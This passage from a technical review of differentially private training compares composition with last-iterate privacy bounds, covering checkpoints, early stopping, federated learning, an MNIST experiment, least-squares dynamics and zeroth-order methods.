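| Training run | What the last-iterate bound assumes | μ, composition | μ, last iterate | Better choice | What may be published |
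|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, 100 steps | Smooth, strongly convex loss | 1 | 0.96 | Almost equal | Every model, at μ = 1 |
| Long run, 10,000 steps, strongly convex | Smooth, strongly convex loss | 10 | 1.41 | Last iterate | Final model only |
| Long run, 10,000 steps, convex, D = 0.01 | Smooth convex loss, projection | 10 | 1.41 | Last iterate | Final model only |
| Long run, 10,000 steps, convex, D = 1 | Smooth convex loss, projection | 10 | 14.1 | Composition | Every model |
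| Single pass, last record | Smooth convex loss | 1 | 1 | Equal | Every model |
| Single pass, first record | Smooth convex loss | 1 | 0.03 | Last iterate | Final model only |
| Clipped neural network, 10,000 steps | Bounded domain and known smoothness, rarely available | 10 | – | Composition | Every model |

The Lipschitz constant c determines how long a strongly convex run must be before the last-iterate bound gives a usefully stronger guarantee than composition. Bok and colleagues list values of μ for the same single-step privacy loss as in the running example. After 1,000 steps, composition gives 3.16, while their formula gives 0.49 for c = 0.92, 1.41 for c = 0.99 and 1.98 for c = 0.995. Composition reaches these three values after about 24, 199 and 394 steps.

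Composition is the only practical choice for neural networks trained with clipped gradients. Bok calls last-iterate results complementary to composition because those results require restrictive assumptions such as convexity. Yet a smaller bound would help neural networks most. In the results from 2022 and earlier that Modi and colleagues quote for the image dataset CIFAR-10, the best accuracy was about 60% at ε ≈ 1, and getting above 80% took an ε of about 8. Training without privacy reaches more than 99%.

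### What removes the last-iterate guarantee

A last-iterate bound holds only if the intermediate models stay secret and nobody bases a decision on them. Modi and colleagues point out that a developer can often ensure secrecy by computing all the gradients in-house and publishing no checkpoints.

*Published checkpoints.* Suppose the developer in the strongly convex example publishes a model after every 1,000 of the 10,000 steps. Each stretch of training then starts from a model the attacker knows and has a guarantee of μ = 1.41. The squares of these values add up over the ten stretches, so the guarantee for the whole run is μ = 1.41·√10 ≈ 4.5. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, μ is 9.6, which is hardly better than the 10 from composition. The same calculation applies to a company that publishes a model, trains it further on the same records and publishes it again.

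*Updates that others see.* In ordinary federated learning, the server and the participants see the model in every round, so only composition applies. It covers the server only if users add noise before sending their updates. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) proves convergent bounds by extending shifted interpolation to smooth local losses. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) studies users who train over a shared radio channel without adding artificial noise, and bounds the privacy loss by a constant independent of the number of rounds. Both arguments assume that the intermediate models stay hidden, so they protect against an outsider who receives only the final model, but not against a participant who sees each round.

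Developers often use early stopping, where they watch a validation score during training and keep the best model. This choice depends on intermediate models, even if the validation data are public.

μ can be larger when the developer looks at the models to decide when to stop. In the earlier example with the loss ½‖w − xᵢ‖² and a step size of 1, each model is the average record plus fresh noise, and μ is 0.1 after any fixed number of steps. Suppose the model has one weight, and the average record is 0 in one dataset and 0.1 noise standard deviations in the other. The developer publishes the first model whose weight exceeds 3.8 noise standard deviations, or the model after 10,000 steps if none does. The published weight exceeds this threshold with probability 51% on the first dataset and 66% on the second. If μ were still 0.1, the second probability could be at most 55%.

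A developer who doesn't want to fix the number of steps in advance can treat every inspected model as published. In the strongly convex example, inspecting the model every 1,000 steps then gives μ = 4.5. If the validation records are also private, they need their own privacy accounting.

### An experiment on handwritten digits

Bok and colleagues compared the accountings on logistic regression with MNIST's 60,000 training images. They used batches of 1,500 in a fixed order, a step size of 0.05 and σ = 0.01. They clipped feature vectors to length 8 and gradients to length 5, then added the gradient of the penalty 0.001‖w‖², so m is 0.002. The table shows ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

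| Passes | Composition, fixed order | Ye and Shokri, fixed order | Bok and colleagues, fixed order | Composition, random batches | Test accuracy, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 90.1% |
| 100 | 49.9 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 83.8 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 10.1 | 91.4% |

Composition gives a weak guarantee when batches are used in a fixed order, but a developer who relies on composition would draw them at random. Accuracy with random batches was within 0.03 percentage points of accuracy with fixed-order batches, and after 50 passes composition with random batches gives almost the same ε as the last-iterate bound. The difference between the two ε values grows with longer training.

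At equal privacy, the gain in accuracy is very small. Random batches reached 91.0% accuracy after 100 passes with ε = 6.7, and a fixed order with twice the penalty reached the same accuracy after 200 passes with ε = 7.1. The last-iterate bound is far from levelling off in these runs. With the weaker penalty, c is 0.9999, and μ approaches its limit of 2.4 only after about a thousand passes.

The last-iterate values also depend on a condition that this experiment doesn't meet. They use the c of the unclipped loss, but MNIST has ten classes, and clipping can make the updates of multi-class logistic regression expansive. Suppose every record in a batch has the same features, of length 8, and the same label, and the model gives probability 0.1 to the correct class and 0.6 and 0.3 to two others. A clipped step can then increase the distance between two nearby models by almost 0.9%, while the accounting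 assumes that the distance shrinks by 0.01%. Shortening the features to length 3.5 would solve this, because no gradient could then exceed length 5 and clipping would never take effect. The composition values hold even when the updates are expansive.

### What longer training adds to accuracy

Composition is already enough to reach the best possible worst-case error rates. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta used it to reach an excess training loss of order √d/(nε) for convex losses and d/(n²ε²) for strongly convex ones, up to logarithmic factors (summarised by Watkins and Arora). Matching lower bounds hold for every private algorithm, so a better privacy analysis cannot improve these rates.

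A convergent bound can still improve the constants and allow longer training with the same noise. Bok and colleagues argue that this is useful because typical learning problems are easier than the worst case and benefit from more steps.

The benefit depends on how many steps training requires. The table shows the σ required for μ = 0.5 in the strongly convex running example. On a quadratic loss, noise increases the loss in proportion to σ², and the last column compares this increase under the two accountings.

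| Steps | Starting error left in the flattest direction | σ, composition | σ, last-iterate bound | Loss from noise, composition relative to last iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 1% | 0.086 | 0.056 | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.126 | 0.056 | 5 times |
| 10,000 | practically none | 0.4 | 0.056 | 50 times |

The factor of 50 overstates the advantage, because a developer using composition would stop long before 10,000 steps. If 1% of the starting error is acceptable, the realistic factor is 2.4.

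Longer training also can't remove the noise that each new step adds. Reducing the step size η doesn't help if the developer keeps μ fixed. For small steps, both the limit of μ and the noise left in the model depend on η and σ only through ησ², so a smaller η requires a larger σ and leaves the same amount of noise.

### Exact curves for least squares in high dimension

Worst-case bounds give little information about how accuracy and privacy develop on typical data. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) calculates how both develop for linear regression with a quadratic penalty. The analysis assumes one pass over the data, one record per step, no clipping, and similar numbers of records and weights.

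The analysis replaces training with a continuous random process that drifts down the gradient of the expected loss. The randomness comes from the privacy noise and from which records are in the data. The analysis proves that, as the number of weights grows, the expected loss on new records follows a fixed curve. An integral equation gives this curve as the sum of the loss of noiseless training and contributions from the random records and the privacy noise.

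The privacy analysis approximates the training process by one that is Gaussian at every moment. Replacing a record changes the mean and covariance when training uses that record, and both differences then decay exponentially. The Rényi divergence between the two Gaussians gives a formula for the privacy loss from publishing the last model, several models or their average. If the order of the records is random and secret, the formula also averages over the time at which training uses the replaced record.

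In simulations with 1,000 weights, 1,500 records and σ between 1 and 1.5, the expected loss fell and the privacy loss rose before both levelled off. More noise lowered the privacy loss and raised the expected loss. Lin and colleagues also trained with gradients clipped to length 3, 5 or 7 and applied Ye and Shokri's bound to those runs. Unclipped training reached the lowest expected loss, and its estimated privacy loss was below that bound at similar accuracy.

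The privacy curve is an estimate, not a guarantee. The simulations support the claim that real training has the same distribution as the continuous process, but it remains a conjecture. Lin and colleagues used a quick score to select pairs of records from the simulated data and compared only those pairs. Without clipping, an unusual record could have a far larger effect. The randomness of the other records also counts as noise in the continuous process, whereas differential privacy must hold even against an attacker who knows those records. The comparison with Ye and Shokri is therefore between an estimate for typical records and a bound for the worst ones.

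### Models that travel between users

In decentralised federated learning, the model moves at random from user to user, and each user takes K noisy steps on their own data before passing the model on. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* bounds how much one user can learn about another from the models they receive. Neighbouring datasets here differ in all of one user's records.

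Bok and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed number of noisy steps after a record is used, but the model's travel time between two users is random, so the paper proves a bound for a mixture of travel times. The bound combines the error curves for each travel time t, weighted by the probability that the model first reaches the second user after t moves. An earlier Rényi analysis used the probability that the model is with that user after t moves, which also counts repeat visits. Composition then accounts for all the visits, and a concentration inequality bounds their number with high probability.

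For smooth convex losses, the guarantee for a first visit after t moves is μ = √(K/t)·Δ/σ, where Δ is the largest difference one user's data can make to a gradient. This is the limit of the paper's formula for strongly convex losses. The paper's separate formula for the convex case gives a smaller value, which can't be right. For K = 1 and t = 1 it gives 0.71Δ/σ, but the second user then sees the result of a single noisy step, for which μ = Δ/σ.

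With 256 users on a sparse network and ε = 5, a small convolutional network for MNIST reached 64.7% accuracy under the earlier analysis. Using first-visit probabilities in the Rényi analysis raised this to 70.6%, and replacing Rényi bounds with error curves raised it to 79.2%. None of this gain comes from contraction, because the paper uses plain composition for the local steps of non-convex models.

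### Training without gradients

Clipping every record's gradient takes a lot of memory, which is a problem for large language models. Zeroth-order training avoids this because it needs only loss values. At each step it draws K random orthogonal directions and measures each record's loss a small step forward and backward from the current model along each direction. It then clips the slopes computed from these losses and uses them to update the model. Earlier work privately fine-tuned models with more than 60 billion parameters this way, relying on composition.

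*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* replaces two premises of the shift argument. Zeroth-order methods usually add noise only along the chosen directions, which can't hide a distance between two models in any other direction. The new method therefore also adds some noise in all directions.

The other premise is that the update has a fixed Lipschitz constant. A zeroth-order step changes only the part of the model that lies along the K directions. Ignoring a small error from measuring slopes over a finite distance, it multiplies the squared distance between two models by at most

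1 − υ + c²γ,

where c is the constant for an ordinary gradient step. Here υ is the share of the squared distance that lies along the chosen directions, and γ is the same share after an ordinary gradient step. Both average K/d, but an unlucky draw can make υ small and γ large, and the models may then move apart. The shift lemma doesn't allow even rare exceptions. The proof instead constructs a third run that ends at the same model as one of the two original runs, except with a small probability that it adds to δ.

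With composition, ε grows like √T. For smooth, strongly convex losses on a ball of radius R, the new analysis replaces T, up to constants, with

min( T, MRn√d/(KΔ) ),

where Δ is now the clipping limit for the slopes. More directions per step therefore lower the ceiling on the privacy loss, an advantage that composition doesn't show.

However, the theorem needs a large number of directions, K. With a million weights, n = 1000, M = R = Δ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the curvature from the paper's illustration, m = 0.9, K must be at least 188. With the constants from the proof, the new bound improves on composition after about 60,000 steps. For m = 0.1, K must be above 16,000, and each direction requires two loss evaluations per record. According to the paper, the guarantee is not ready for fine-tuning language models, and it is unclear which practical tasks would allow an ε of at most 1 with reasonable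 accuracy and computation.
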